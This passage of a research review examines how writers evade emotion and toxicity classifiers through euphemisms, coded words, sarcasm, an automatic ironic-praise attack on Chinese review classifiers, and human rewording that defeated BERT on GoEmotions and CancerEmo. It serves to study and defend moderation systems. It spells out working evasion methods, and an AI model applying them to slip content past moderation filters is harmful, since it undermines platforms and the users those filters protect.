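A second competition, in 2024, covered several languages, and *When Does Language Transfer Help?* (2025) reports that combinations of models did well in it. However, knowledge of euphemism doesn't carry over easily from one language to another. In *When Semantic Overlap Is Not Enough*, Biyik, Barak and colleagues (2026) trained a multilingual encoder on English euphemisms that have Turkish equivalents. It reached an F1 of 0.85 in English but 0.68 on the Turkish equivalents, where a simple classifier using the same encoder without fine-tuning reached 0.72.

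Biyik and colleagues also gave the task to GPT-4o, a large language model from 2024, with a definition of euphemism and no examples. The model labeled 59% to 77% of the texts in each group as euphemistic, while the true shares were 49% to 59%. An operator who relied on such a model to find euphemisms would flag many literal uses.

### Finding coded words by masking

Such competitions start from a list of known terms. Zhu and colleagues wanted to find coded words that no list contained. Their method uses BERT's original training task, predicting a hidden word, and needs only a collection of posts and a list of plain words for the forbidden subject.

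1. The program collects every sentence that contains one of the plain words and hides that word. In the invented forum, "Is this counterfeit as good as the Swiss one?" becomes "Is this ___ as good as the Swiss one?"
2. BERT, after further training on the forum's own posts, predicts the hidden word. If none of the plain words is among its top five predictions, the program discards the sentence as too vague. "Why is it so hard to find ___?" could be about almost anything.
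3. For each word in BERT's vocabulary, the program adds up the probability that BERT gives it in the remaining sentences. If "umbrella" gets 0.20 in one sentence and 0.15 in another, its total is 0.35. The words with the highest totals are the candidates.

The method works because a coded word has to appear where the plain word would. A separate procedure then works out what each candidate means. The program hides the candidate in every sentence that contains it, and one classifier discards the sentences unrelated to the forbidden subject. Another classifier predicts which plain word would fit each remaining gap, and the program counts the predictions for each word. Neither classifier needs hand-labelled data. Both learn from sentences in which the program has hidden a plain word, and the first also learns from random sentences with a random word hidden, which serve as examples of unrelated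 text.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on posts about three subjects, and checked the candidates against published slang lists.

| Subject | Posts | Plain words | Correct in top 10 candidates | Correct in top 100 | Right meaning ranked first | Right meaning in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 1,271,907 | 33 | 50% | 36% | 20% | 38% |
| Weapons | 310,898 | 9 | 40% | 20% | 33% | 67% |
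| Sexuality | 2,894,869 | 12 | 70% | 19% | 32% | 64% |

Discarding the vague sentences raised the share of correct candidates in the top 100 for drugs from 26% to 36%. The true precision is probably somewhat higher than these figures, because some candidates counted as errors were real coded words missing from the lists. Zhu and colleagues couldn't measure recall, so it is unknown how many coded words the method missed. At these rates, the method can give a moderator a short list to check, but most of the top 100 would be wrong, and automatically banning them would block a lot of ordinary conversation.

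The method did much worse in preliminary tests on hate speech. Zhu and colleagues think this is because people use slurs loosely and interchangeably with general swearwords, while a coded word for a drug or a weapon has a definite meaning. Anger would probably be difficult for a similar reason, since many words fit the gap in "I am ___ about the news", including words for other emotions, such as "delighted".

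They also tested Perspective, the toxicity classifier, on 1,000 sentences per subject, replacing the plain word in each with one of its substitutes. The average score fell from 0.209 to 0.178 for drugs, from 0.235 to 0.232 for weapons and from 0.612 to 0.522 for sexuality. These drops are small compared with those that misspellings caused for insults in 2017. Perspective measures rudeness, and naming a drug or a weapon isn't especially rude, so those scores were already low. Some of the substitutes were also crude slang themselves.

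### Vocabulary that keeps changing

Conventional euphemisms change too, though usually for social reasons. In what linguists call the "euphemism treadmill", a polite term takes on the bad associations of its subject until people find it offensive and adopt a new one. Coded words can change as soon as moderators recognise them. A filter trained on last year's posts may therefore target codes that the group has already dropped and block people who use those words innocently.

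Evaders can disguise their words only so far, because fewer readers understand the wording as it becomes more obscure. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) deals with this trade-off. "Algospeak" is wording that people adopt in direct response to platform moderation. Unlike a closed group with a private code, its users want a broad audience to understand them. This helps the operator somewhat, because a substitute that has spread widely enough to be useful leaves many examples to learn from.

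Zhu and colleagues couldn't test their method against people trying to evade it. The posts they used came from public forums, where the coded words may have been the normal names for things. They expect the method to resist evasion somewhat, because a writer would have to change the whole context as well as the word, which could confuse the intended readers.

Language models have the same difficulty with unfamiliar codes. *Keyword-Oriented Multimodal Modeling for Euphemism Identification* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 identified the meaning of common coded terms with close to 100% accuracy but had trouble with rare ones.

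The most recent test, *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), uses newer models and a set of 1,400 TikTok captions and 600 Bluesky posts collected between October 2025 and May 2026. Two annotators marked every expression with an indirect or coded meaning and found at least one in 44.8% of the posts. The researchers deliberately included many posts with terms likely to carry such meanings, so this figure doesn't estimate how common such language is. The marked expressions include misspellings and emoji as well as coded words and roundabout phrases.

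Each model got the same four worked examples, either alone or with a description of 11 ways to disguise a meaning. These include giving an existing word a new sense that a group shares and describing a thing without naming it. The table shows each model's results with and without the description.

| Model | Accuracy on whole posts | Share of marked expressions found | Precision on expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
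| GPT-5.4 | 78.5% → 84.3% | 48.3% → 62.3% | 79.1% → 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% → 83.2% | 61.8% → 66.0% | 74.6% → 72.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 79.8% → 82.8% | 53.4% → 58.9% | 68.3% → 71.3% |

Even with the description, the models missed between 34% and 41% of the expressions. They still did much better than two older kinds of classifier, which reached about 68% accuracy on whole posts when no search term appeared in both the training and the test data. That split imitates the arrival of a new coded term and is stricter than the one used in the 2022 competition.

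Describing the methods of disguise has an advantage over listing the disguised words when those words keep changing. For GPT-5.4, though, the gain came with more false alarms on individual expressions. The annotators also marked indirect wording regardless of its purpose, so a correct detection doesn't mean that a post breaks a rule or conveys a particular emotion. An operator would still have to work out what the writer meant and classify that meaning.

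## Irony and sarcasm

Misspellings, synonyms and euphemisms weaken the evidence for an emotion. Sarcasm does too, but it also adds evidence for a different emotion. A classifier that relies on words like "wonderful" and "honest" could give a high joy score to the constructed sarcastic complaint about the money.

This matters to an operator who sends texts with no clear label to a human moderator. A misspelled complaint may score low on every emotion and reach the moderator, but a sarcastic one with a joy score of 0.9 would not. If the site also promotes cheerful posts, it could promote the sarcastic complaint.

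Researchers differ on how to separate irony from sarcasm. Maynard and Greenwood (2014), in *Who cares about sarcastic tweets?*, treat them as the same thing, a statement whose writer means the opposite. Abu Farha, Oprea and colleagues (2022), in *SemEval-2022 Task 6*, sort ironic speech into six categories, including overstatement, rhetorical questions and understatement. Understatement overlaps with euphemisms such as "not best pleased".

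### The cost to sentiment analysis

Maynard and Greenwood collected 134 tweets with the hashtag #sarcasm and labelled their sentences by hand. Of the 68 sentences that expressed an opinion, 62 were negative. Their sentiment classifier scored words from a lexicon and adjusted for negation and intensifiers. It found 44 of the opinions but got the polarity right on only 12 of them (27%). Adding rules for sarcasm raised this to 34 (77%).

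The gain is large, but the test was small, and 91% of the opinions in it were negative. A program that labelled every opinion "negative" would have been more accurate than the classifier with its new rules.

The simplest rule is to reverse the sentiment of every sarcastic sentence, but this often gives the wrong result. One tweet reads "I am not happy that I woke up at 5:15 this morning" and ends with #greatstart and #sarcasm. Only #greatstart is sarcastic, so reversing the whole sentence would make an openly negative opinion positive. Another tweet, "It's not like I wanted to eat breakfast anyway", is negative if the writer is being sarcastic, but it contains no positive opinion to reverse. Maynard and Greenwood therefore wrote rules that also use the sentiment in the hashtags.

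These rules depend on the writer announcing the sarcasm, which an evader has no reason to do. Most other people don't announce it either. *iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) contains 777 sarcastic tweets collected from the people who wrote them, and none had #sarcasm or a similar tag.

### What writers mean and what readers notice

Oprea and Magdy asked Twitter users for one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets they had already posted. For each sarcastic tweet, the writer explained the sarcasm and wrote a non-sarcastic version with the same message. Three other people then judged whether each tweet in a test set was sarcastic, and their majority vote determined its label for perceived sarcasm.

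The readers missed the sarcasm in 26 of the 87 tweets that the writers had meant sarcastically (30%). Of the 111 tweets the readers perceived as sarcastic, the writers had meant 50 (45%) sincerely. This happened even though Oprea and Magdy had chosen readers of the same gender and country to reduce differences in how people understand sarcasm.

A sarcastic text can have two defensible labels. Under SemEval-2025's perceived-emotion standard, a classifier that labels sarcastic praise "joy" is correct if most readers take the praise at face value. The person it is aimed at may still recognise the insult, because they know the writer and what happened before. If someone uses sarcasm to evade a classifier, part of a public audience will therefore miss the insult, but this is probably much less of a problem in a private message.

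Abu Farha and colleagues used the same approach for a 2022 competition, which attracted 60 teams. In one task, a program had to decide whether a single English text was sarcastic. In another, it had to tell a sarcastic text from its writer's plain version. In one pair, the sarcastic text begins "Gotta love people who follow you and unfollow" and the plain version begins "I dislike people who follow me".

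| Task (English) | Measure | Guessing | BERT baseline | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One text, sarcastic or not | F1 on sarcastic texts | 0.25 (always "sarcastic") | 0.348 | 0.605 |
| Sarcastic text and plain version | Accuracy | 50% | 76.5% | 87.0% |

The two measures aren't directly comparable, but even the best team struggled to classify single texts. A live filter has this harder task because it has no plain version of the text to compare.

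These pairs could help researchers study evasion, since the writer has confirmed that both versions carry the same message. But they have no sentiment or emotion labels, and the strength of feeling can differ between versions. In a pair from *X-PuDu at SemEval-2022 Task 6* (2022), learning a lot of history in one night "is gonna kill me" in the sarcastic version and "is going to be a challenge" in the plain one. A classifier that found less distress in the plain version would probably be right.

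### Automatic ironic praise

Yi and Huang (2024), in *IAE*, turned irony into an automatic attack on sentiment classifiers. Their program rewrites negative Chinese reviews in four steps.

1. It builds a table of nouns and the adjectives that people use with them, taken from reviews, social media posts and news. For each pair, it divides the number of positive sentences that contain the pair by the number of negative ones. A ratio above 1 makes the pair positive and a ratio below 1 makes it negative. The researchers decide by hand if the ratio is exactly 1. The finished table has 114,383 pairs for 30,111 nouns.
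2. It analyses the grammar of a review to find the adjective that carries the judgment and the noun it describes. In a complaint about a "terrible goalkeeper" who let in six goals, these are "terrible" and "goalkeeper".
3. It looks up positive adjectives for that noun and keeps the one that makes the most probable sentence, judging by how often neighbouring words occur together. "Terrible" becomes "talented". The table helps to avoid unsuitable opposites, such as calling a disgusting man "delicious" when "elegant" would fit.
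4. It adds a sentence of general praise, such as "It is really praiseworthy". To choose the sentence, it tries each option on a local classifier that the attacker has trained, and picks one that causes an error. If none does, it uses the longest.

The attack sends no queries to the target, so limiting repeated attempts would not stop it. Yi and Huang tested it on 500 negative reviews from Meituan, a food-delivery platform, and 500 from Amazon. They trained the local and target classifiers on separate halves of the remaining reviews. The table gives the accuracy of three target classifiers. TextCNN and BiLSTM are older, smaller networks than BERT.

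| Reviews | Local classifier | TextCNN | BiLSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meituan | No attack | 88.5% | 89.4% | 93.4% |
| Meituan | TextCNN | 46.4% | 20.4% | 45.6% |
| Meituan | BiLSTM | 32.4% | 41.6% | 54.2% |
| Meituan | BERT | 70.0% | 87.6% | 37.0% |
| Amazon | No attack | 90.0% | 93.6% | 94.4% |
| Amazon | TextCNN | 33.8% | 32.2% | 60.2% |
| Amazon | BiLSTM | 72.0% | 72.8% | 53.8% |
| Amazon | BERT | 88.0% | 88.6% | 67.0% |

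At worst, irony cut BERT's accuracy on Meituan reviews from 93.4% to 37.0%, an attack success rate of about 60% if the reviews it had already mislabelled stayed wrong. (Yi and Huang's text gives the starting accuracy as 89.8%, but their results table gives 93.4%.) Two comparison attacks, which replaced important words with characters that look or sound similar, left BERT's accuracy at 84.6% to 89.2%. However, these character attacks sometimes did more harm than irony to the smaller networks.

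### The swapped word and the added praise

The local classifier affects only the fourth step, where the attacker chooses which praise to add. The swapped adjective is the same with every local classifier, so the differences between the attacked rows for each dataset must come from the added sentence.

On Meituan reviews, the BiLSTM's accuracy was 20.4% with praise chosen using TextCNN and 87.6% with praise chosen using BERT. The second figure is close to its accuracy without an attack, even though the program had also replaced the negative adjectives, so most of the damage to this network evidently came from the added praise. The attack therefore resembles the one in which Gröndahl and colleagues appended harmless words to hateful comments, except that here the added words are positive and a reader can understand them as part of the irony.

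BERT's accuracy fell to 54.2% or lower with all three choices of praise, so the swapped adjective may have contributed more to that drop. Testing each change alone would have settled the question, but Yi and Huang don't report doing so.

The attack also transferred unevenly between classifiers. Praise chosen using the BiLSTM reduced BERT's accuracy on Meituan reviews to 54.2%, but praise chosen using BERT hardly affected the BiLSTM. Yi and Huang suggest that examples built on more accurate classifiers may transfer less well, though three classifiers are too few to establish that. The results show that an evader doesn't need a copy of the target classifier. On Amazon reviews, praise chosen using either of the smaller networks fooled BERT more often than praise chosen using BERT itself.

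### When readers recognise the irony

Four native Chinese speakers judged a mix of original reviews and ironic versions that had fooled a classifier. They recognised the negative sentiment in 86 of 100 ironic Meituan reviews and 84 of 100 ironic Amazon reviews, compared with 91 and 90 of the originals. BERT mislabelled the ironic versions of 60% of the Meituan reviews it had previously got right. If the sample is representative, people would still read 86% of those versions as negative, which is about half of the reviews BERT had got right. The ironic versions were less fluent, scoring 3.50 for Meituan and 3.75 for Amazon out of 5, compared with 4.25 and 4.50 for the originals.

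This is better evidence than the automatic measure Yi and Huang also used, which calculates the distance between the words of two texts. They write that this distance was always smaller for irony than for the character attacks, but it was about twice as large with BERT as the local classifier on Meituan reviews. A small distance would also be weak evidence that the meaning was preserved, since the attack replaces a word with one of opposite sentiment and relies on the reader to reverse the sentiment.

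Yi and Huang then examined 100 failures, which either hadn't fooled the classifier or had lost the original sentiment.

| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The rest of the text did not support the irony | 38% |
| Errors in the grammatical analysis | 29% |
| Text longer than 50 Chinese characters | 26% |
| No clear cause | 7% |

Ironic praise needs a fact in the text that contradicts it. "Talented goalkeeper" is ironic because the sentence still mentions the six goals. Another reviewer called the food unpalatable and advised going to a different restaurant. Changing "unpalatable" to "delicious" loses the complaint because no remaining fact about the food contradicts the praise. Someone trying to evade a classifier therefore has to keep some evidence of what went wrong, and a classifier that understood the situation could use that evidence too. Long reviews are harder to disguise because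 they usually contain more complaints.

A person could avoid many of these failures by writing the irony directly, and so could succeed more often than the program did. The study is also narrow, covering one language, mostly short reviews, two sentiment labels and classifiers that were already old in 2024, and it tests no defence.

### From negative sentiment to anger

Yi and Huang's readers had to decide only whether a review was positive or negative. An emotion classifier has the harder task of identifying which emotion the text conveys. The plain complaint about the goalkeeper sounds angry, but the ironic version could convey anger, annoyance, contempt or amusement. A program can't recover the right emotion just by reversing its first answer, because joy, unlike positive sentiment, has no single opposite among the emotion labels.

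Evidence on irony and sarcasm is scarce, although the study of rephrased GoEmotions comments includes misleading texts. *When Text Is Not Enough* (Chirowski, Czerniak and colleagues, 2026) reports a related result, though it did not test sarcasm. The researchers trained a RoBERTa emotion classifier on sentences from unscripted television and tested it on English translations of 791 sentences from a Polish cooking competition. It mislabelled 18 of the 35 angry sentences, most often as joy or surprise.

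Chirowski and colleagues found that a few striking words often dominated the classifier's decision, and they suggest that it detected strong emotion but did not reliably tell pleasant from unpleasant. Sarcasm would mislead such a classifier because, as Maynard and Greenwood observe, people being sarcastic tend to choose emphatic praise such as "excellent" over a mild word like "good".

But some of the errors have other explanations. The people who labelled the test sentences could see and hear the speakers, whereas the classifier had only a translated transcript. Surprise was also by far the most common label in the training data, which would make the classifier more likely to predict it.

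### Detecting sarcasm before scoring

One possible remedy is to run a sarcasm detector first and reverse the sentiment of any text it flags. This works only if the detector rarely flags sincere texts. Oprea and Magdy tested seven detectors on their writer-labelled tweets, and the best reached an F1 of 0.364, although it scored 0.874 on a dataset that used hashtags as labels. It caught 69 of the 87 sarcastic tweets, but its precision was only 0.236, so it also flagged about 223 of the 372 non-sarcastic ones. Reversing the sentiment of every flagged tweet would have affected about three non-sarcastic tweets for each sarcastic one.

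Joint training avoids this separate step. One encoder feeds two output layers, one for sentiment and one for sarcasm, and training lowers a combined loss:

L = L_sentiment + λ L_sarcasm

The number λ sets the weight of the sarcasm task. The encoder has to represent sincere and sarcastic praise differently to do well on both tasks, and the sentiment layer can then use that difference. An emotion classifier could use the same design with its own output layer.

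Good sarcasm labels are hard to get. A network trained on hashtags learns to detect sarcasm that people announce, while one trained on readers' judgments learns to detect sarcasm that strangers notice. Adding sentiment features doesn't solve this. One of the seven detectors used them, and its F1 was 0.666 on an older dataset but 0.318 on the writer-labelled tweets.

Maynard and Greenwood found that better sarcasm detection greatly improved sentiment labels, but only for tweets explicitly marked as sarcastic. Neither Oprea and Magdy nor Abu Farha and colleagues measured this effect. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska got mixed results when they trained small sentiment networks on sarcastic examples, which is also reason for caution.

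### Adding context

Many sarcastic texts don't contain enough information for anyone to recognise the sarcasm. "Great work, as always" could be a compliment or an insult, and the reader can't tell which without knowing how the work went. A classifier could use earlier messages in the conversation, or the writer's history, to look for a contradiction between the praise and the situation.

Oprea and Magdy describe several detectors that use context about the writer. Some summarise the writer's earlier tweets as a list of numbers, and one adds estimates of personality. The published results were encouraging but came from datasets labelled by hashtag or by outside readers. Oprea and Magdy tested only the text-based part of one such detector, so the low scores they report don't show how well context works.

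Programs in the 2022 competition were given only the text. Abu Farha and colleagues concluded that future datasets should include writers' earlier statements and social background, because a writer's intentions may be unclear without this context. To use it, an operator would have to store and analyse much more about each user than it would for a filter that scores one post at a time. New accounts would also have little history to use.

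### Low confidence as a warning

An approach that needs fewer resources is to withhold a label when the classifier's confidence is low. *When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax* (Shroff, 2026) tested whether sarcasm lowers confidence, using a RoBERTa sentiment classifier and the tweets from the 2022 competition. The classifier's average confidence was 0.741 on 867 sarcastic tweets and 0.770 on 2,601 others.

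The difference is statistically significant, but it is too small to identify individual sarcastic tweets. Shroff's test statistic implies that a randomly chosen sarcastic tweet will have lower confidence than a randomly chosen non-sarcastic one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The tweets had no sentiment labels, so the test couldn't show how often the classifier was wrong about them.

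In a test on ordinary business reviews, not sarcastic text, withholding answers with confidence below 0.6 raised the classifier's accuracy from 82.2% to 88.9%. This excluded 14% of the reviews, and Shroff chose the threshold using the same data, which may exaggerate the gain. The results suggest that the method can filter out some uncertain answers, but they give little reason to expect it to filter out confident mistakes about sarcasm.

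### Language models and sarcasm

Large language models are trained on far more conversation than a sarcasm dataset contains, and they can use general knowledge, such as the fact that people rarely enjoy going to the dentist, but early results were mixed. *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs LLaMA on Multilingual Sentiment Analysis* (2024) compared four models on 20 texts in each of 10 languages. ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4 and Gemini Pro rated most of the ambiguous situations sensibly but often missed irony and sarcasm. LLaMA 2 tended to rate texts too positively, which would help someone using sarcasm to hide negative sentiment from a classifier.

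Song and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4 roughly matched humans on sentiment, emotional intensity and political stance but had trouble with sarcasm. *Sarc7* (2025) reports that language models generally classify sarcasm poorly, and proposes a benchmark with seven types of sarcasm and a method that uses emotional cues.

GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 date from 2023, and much stronger models have since replaced them, so their failures are weak evidence about a filter built today. Shroff's 2026 study included a newer but small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, which labelled the sentiment of 300 tweets ten times each. Variation among the ten labels modestly predicted which answers were wrong. Given one wrong and one right answer, the wrong one came with more variation about 65% of the time. But "right" meant agreeing with a majority vote of model answers, so an error that the model made consistently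 would count as correct. Measuring how well a current model handles sarcasm would require sarcastic texts with human emotion labels, preferably from both the writer and the readers.

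## Emotion expressed without emotion words

A sarcastic writer uses emotion words that suggest the wrong emotion. A writer can also leave out emotion words and describe only what happened. "When my child was born", from the ISEAR collection of emotional events, contains no emotion words, but most readers would infer joy.

Psychologists explain this inference with appraisal theory, which holds that an emotion arises from how a person judges an event against their own goals, needs and ability to respond. A reader who knows the event can make roughly the same judgment. In *Appraisal Theories for Emotion Classification in Text* (2020), Hofmann, Troiano and colleagues labeled event descriptions with such judgments and found that high-quality labels improved emotion classification. A classifier that has learned only which words go with which emotion cannot make these judgments when the words are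 missing.

### A contest with the emotion word hidden

A 2018 competition seemed to show that classifiers could recognize emotions without emotion words. Klinger, De Clercq and colleagues (*IEST*, 2018) collected tweets containing an emotion word followed by "that", "when" or "because", so that the rest of the tweet probably gives the cause of the emotion. They hid the emotion word, and teams had to predict which of six emotions it expressed. In "It's ___ when you feel like you are invisible to others", the answer is sadness. There were 153,383 tweets for training and 28,757 for testing.

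| Who predicted the emotion | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Best of 30 teams | 0.71 |
| Organisers' baseline, using single words and word pairs | 0.60 |
| People, on a sample of 900 tweets | 0.45 |

*Amobee at IEST 2018* (Rozental, Fleischer and Kelrich, 2018) describes the winning system, which combined several models. One was a language model trained on five billion tweets, which estimated how likely words for each emotion were to fill the gap. Even the simple baseline was more accurate than people on the 900-tweet sample, at about 54% compared with 47%.

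Klinger and colleagues suspected that the systems used regularities in the wording around the gap, so the results may not show that classifiers can infer emotion from a situation, or do it better than people. They urged researchers to check whether the models inferred anything from the situations.

One good reason for doubt is that the gap reveals that the writer used an emotion word and where it stood, whereas a message that leaves the emotion unstated has no gap. Many tweets also kept strong clues, such as "ewww" for disgust or "depression" for sadness, and some kept other emotion words. A flaw in the data made some tweets easy too. The program that hid the words didn't check for a space before them, so in "unhappy" it could hide "happy", leave "un" and label the tweet "joy". Every team gave the expected answer on several such tweets.

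The human score is also hard to interpret, because the correct answer was the emotion of the word the writer had used, and people often write "disgusted" when they are angry. The human judges labelled the disgust tweets "anger" about twice as often as "disgust" (195 times versus 92). Those "anger" labels were scored as errors, though the judges may have understood the tweets. The systems could learn from 153,383 examples which word Twitter users tend to choose.

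### Rewording until BERT fails

*Hard Emotion Test Evaluation Sets for Language Models* (Sosea and Caragea, 2025) is the most direct test of adversarial rewording on emotion classifiers. People removed the emotion words by hand, whereas nobody in the 2018 competition reworded anything. The test also comes close to the controlled experiment needed to follow up on the GoEmotions scores for gratitude and grief.

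One BERT classifier was trained on GoEmotions and another on CancerEmo, a set of posts from an online health forum labelled with Plutchik's eight emotions. BERT correctly labelled 1,745 of 3,067 GoEmotions test texts and 1,603 of 2,254 CancerEmo texts. Five undergraduates with a background in linguistics and language technology then reworded the correctly labelled texts, one student per text.

The student saw the text and its correct label, then typed a new version meant to keep the meaning and the emotion but express the emotion less openly. BERT classified the new version immediately, and the student saw BERT's confidence in the correct label. If the correct label still had the highest confidence, the student tried again, up to four times. The resulting test sets are called GoEmotions.v2 and CancerEmo.v2.

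| Outcome | GoEmotions | CancerEmo |
|---|---|---|
| BERT failed on the first rewording | 523 | 498 |
| BERT failed on the second | 705 | 732 |
| BERT failed on the third | 276 | 194 |
| BERT failed on the fourth | 148 | 118 |
| The student never succeeded | 93 | 61 |
| Attack success rate within four tries | 94.7% | 96.2% |

The figures for the fourth rewording assume that the published counts for that round include the failures, because the rounds add up to the right totals only if they do. The split may still be slightly off. These counts imply 6,985 rewordings, but Sosea and Caragea report 6,104.

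The students had at most four attempts per text, yet they succeeded more often than TextFooler did in Jin and colleagues' tests on film reviews, where it used more than 100 queries per text. About 30% of the students' first attempts worked, before they had any feedback on that text, so limiting repeated attempts would be a weak defence against a person who knows what to change. However, each student had gone through three rounds of training on 50 texts, with comments from experts, and they saw how BERT responded to hundreds of texts over three months.

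A rewording counted as successful if BERT predicted any different label. GoEmotions has fine-grained labels, so the change could be as small as from anger to annoyance, and Sosea and Caragea don't report which labels BERT assigned. But the success rate was just as high on CancerEmo, which has eight clearly distinct emotions, so confusion between similar emotions can't explain most of the successes.

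### One sad post in five versions

One of the published examples is a post by someone whose wife has left and who has relapsed after seven years "clean".

| Version | Wording | Confidence in sadness | Highest-scoring label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "Wife left me and I am just broken", a relapse, and no longer seeing a point | 0.78 | Sadness |
| First rewording | The wife's leaving "has caused me to relapse" | 0.47 | Sadness |
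| Second | She is "abandoning me", and the writer has stopped "being clean" | 0.42 | Sadness |
| Third | She is "not wanting to be with me" | 0.48 | Sadness |
| Fourth | The writer has returned to "my old habits" | 0.23 | Another label |

The study counts the first three rewordings as failed attacks because sadness still had the highest score. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would have missed the post after the first rewording. For texts like this, the attack success rates above understate how easily a writer can get past such a filter.

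The example also shows how hard it is to reword a post without changing its message. The first rewording drops both "I am just broken" and the remark about not seeing a point, which is the most alarming part of the post. Some of the fall from 0.78 to 0.47 may be correct, because the new version conveys less despair. If an operator used the sadness score to find people who need help, the rewording would have removed what the operator was looking for. The fall from 0.47 to 0.23 is better evidence that BERT depends on particular words. The first and fourth versions report nearly the same facts, a wife who leaves and a return to drug use after seven years, but the fourth avoids "leaving" and "relapse".

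In a second published example, a single step, changing "thank you" to "shout out to you", cut BERT's confidence in gratitude from 0.99 to 0.21. The drop fits what Demszky and colleagues found about the words that signal gratitude. It is unclear whether a reader who saw only the new version would call it gratitude or approval.

### Explicit, implicit and misleading texts

Sosea and Caragea sorted the texts into explicit, implicit and misleading ones with the EmoLex lexicon to see what the rewordings had changed. Explicit texts contain at least one explicit emotion word. "Not sure what will happen to me when I get home" is implicit and conveys fear. "Amazing, I love when the rules change just before the deadline" is misleading because its cheerful words convey anger.

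BERT correctly labelled 1,745 texts from GoEmotions, of which 886 (51%) were explicit, and 1,603 from CancerEmo, of which 954 (60%) were explicit. The reworded versions included 2.5 times as many implicit texts and twice as many misleading ones as the originals.

These counts support the view that emotion words make a text easy to classify, but they also show that BERT did more than match words to a lexicon. Nearly half of its correct answers on GoEmotions were for texts with no listed word for the right emotion. Some of those texts probably contained emotion words that EmoLex doesn't list, since GoEmotions has many emotions that EmoLex lacks. Sosea and Caragea don't explain how they matched the two schemes.

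Missing emotion words don't explain all of BERT's errors either, since many of the texts it mislabelled contained explicit emotion words. The texts it mislabelled before any rewording averaged about 0.6 such words each, while the fourth rewordings averaged about 0.33.

The share of misleading texts rose with each round, and by the fourth it was close to the share of explicit ones. Sosea and Caragea conclude that misleading cues are the most effective way to make the classifier fail. That doesn't follow, because a text reached the fourth round only if three attempts to make the classifier fail had not worked. The students may have turned to misleading words when nothing else worked. Negation had a smaller role. Students added more negations in the first rewording, such as changing "I feel good" to "I don't feel bad at all", but the share of texts with negations levelled off in later rounds.

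### Scores on the reworded texts

Sosea and Caragea then tested other classifiers on the same texts. The table gives macro-F1 on GoEmotions. XLNet is an encoder similar to BERT, and eMLM is a version of BERT pretrained with emotion words hidden more often than other words. OPT-IML is an open language model from 2022, here fine-tuned on the GoEmotions training set. ChatGPT got an instruction and a list of labels but no examples ("zero-shot").

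| Classifier | Original | Back-translated | First rewording | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| XLNet | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| eMLM | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| OPT-IML, fine-tuned | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| ChatGPT, zero-shot | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

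Untargeted rewording did little harm by comparison. Back-translation, in which a program translated each text into German and back, lowered BERT's score only from 0.59 to 0.55. The translated versions kept most of the emotion words. Random synonym swaps also did little harm in Jin and colleagues' test of sentiment classifiers.

Most of the fall in BERT's score from 0.59 to 0.05 results from how the test sets were built, so the size of the fall is not a reliable measure of how badly BERT handles implicit emotion. For each new set, the students reworded only the texts that BERT still labelled correctly and kept the versions it had already mislabelled. Each set also includes the 1,322 texts that BERT mislabelled from the start. By the fourth set, the BERT classifier that the students attacked could be right only on the 93 texts they had failed to disguise, or 3% of the total, so its score was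 bound to be near zero.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied this selection effect in other language tasks. They found that test sets people build to fool one model tend to lower that model's scores more than other models' scores. They also found that automatically filtering for difficult examples keeps too many that human annotators disagree on, so comparisons between models depend on the most disputed labels. GoEmotions is especially vulnerable to this problem because its raters disagreed so often.

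The other classifiers' scores are more informative, since the students never saw them. RoBERTa's and XLNet's scores fell almost exactly as far as BERT's. TextFooler's altered film reviews, by contrast, had little effect on classifiers other than the one they were built to fool. One explanation is that encoders all depend on emotion words, so rewordings that remove those words tend to work against all of them. Another is that some rewordings no longer express the labelled emotion, so any sensible classifier would disagree with the label. Both are probably true to some extent.

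The set of first rewordings gives the fairest comparison, because it includes every first attempt whether or not it fooled BERT. On that set, RoBERTa's score dropped by 0.12, BERT's by 0.10 and ChatGPT's by 0.08. These drops are significant but not severe, and they understate the effect of rewording because 43% of the texts in the set were not reworded.

Another reason not to rely on the later sets is that ChatGPT's F1 on CancerEmo fell from 0.48 to 0.22 between the second and third sets, although only 373 of the 2,254 texts (17%) should differ. Macro-F1 can fall by more than the share of texts that changed, particularly if the changes affect rare emotions, but a drop this large is hard to reconcile with the published description of the sets.

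ChatGPT did better than the fine-tuned encoders on every reworded GoEmotions set, but on CancerEmo it scored 0.61 after the first rewording, against BERT's 0.62. Sosea and Caragea don't say which version of ChatGPT they used, and models have improved greatly since, so these scores are a poor guide to how a language model used as a filter would perform today.

### Whether the emotion survived the rewording

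All these results depend on the reworded texts still conveying the original emotion. The students had a reason to let that emotion weaken, since a less angry version is more likely to get past an anger classifier.

Sosea and Caragea took 175 texts from each dataset and had a separate group of annotators check that the original and the rewording were similar in meaning and conveyed the same emotion. They report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75 between these annotators and the students. Alpha measures how far people agree beyond what chance would produce:

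α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so 0.75 is fairly high. But it isn't the share of rewordings that kept the emotion, which Sosea and Caragea don't report. The nearest figure comes from the students' training, where experts judged 86% of the rewordings acceptable in the first round and 96% in the last. If 96% also held for the finished GoEmotions set, about 70 of the 1,745 texts would have the wrong label. At 80%, about 350 would, and many of the answers counted as classifier errors would be correct.

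Rewordings that lose the emotion are unlikely to be spread evenly across the texts. They are especially likely to change the classifier's answer, and the procedure keeps rewordings that do. Among texts that took four attempts, the emotion could be lost much more often than a check on a sample from all rounds would show.

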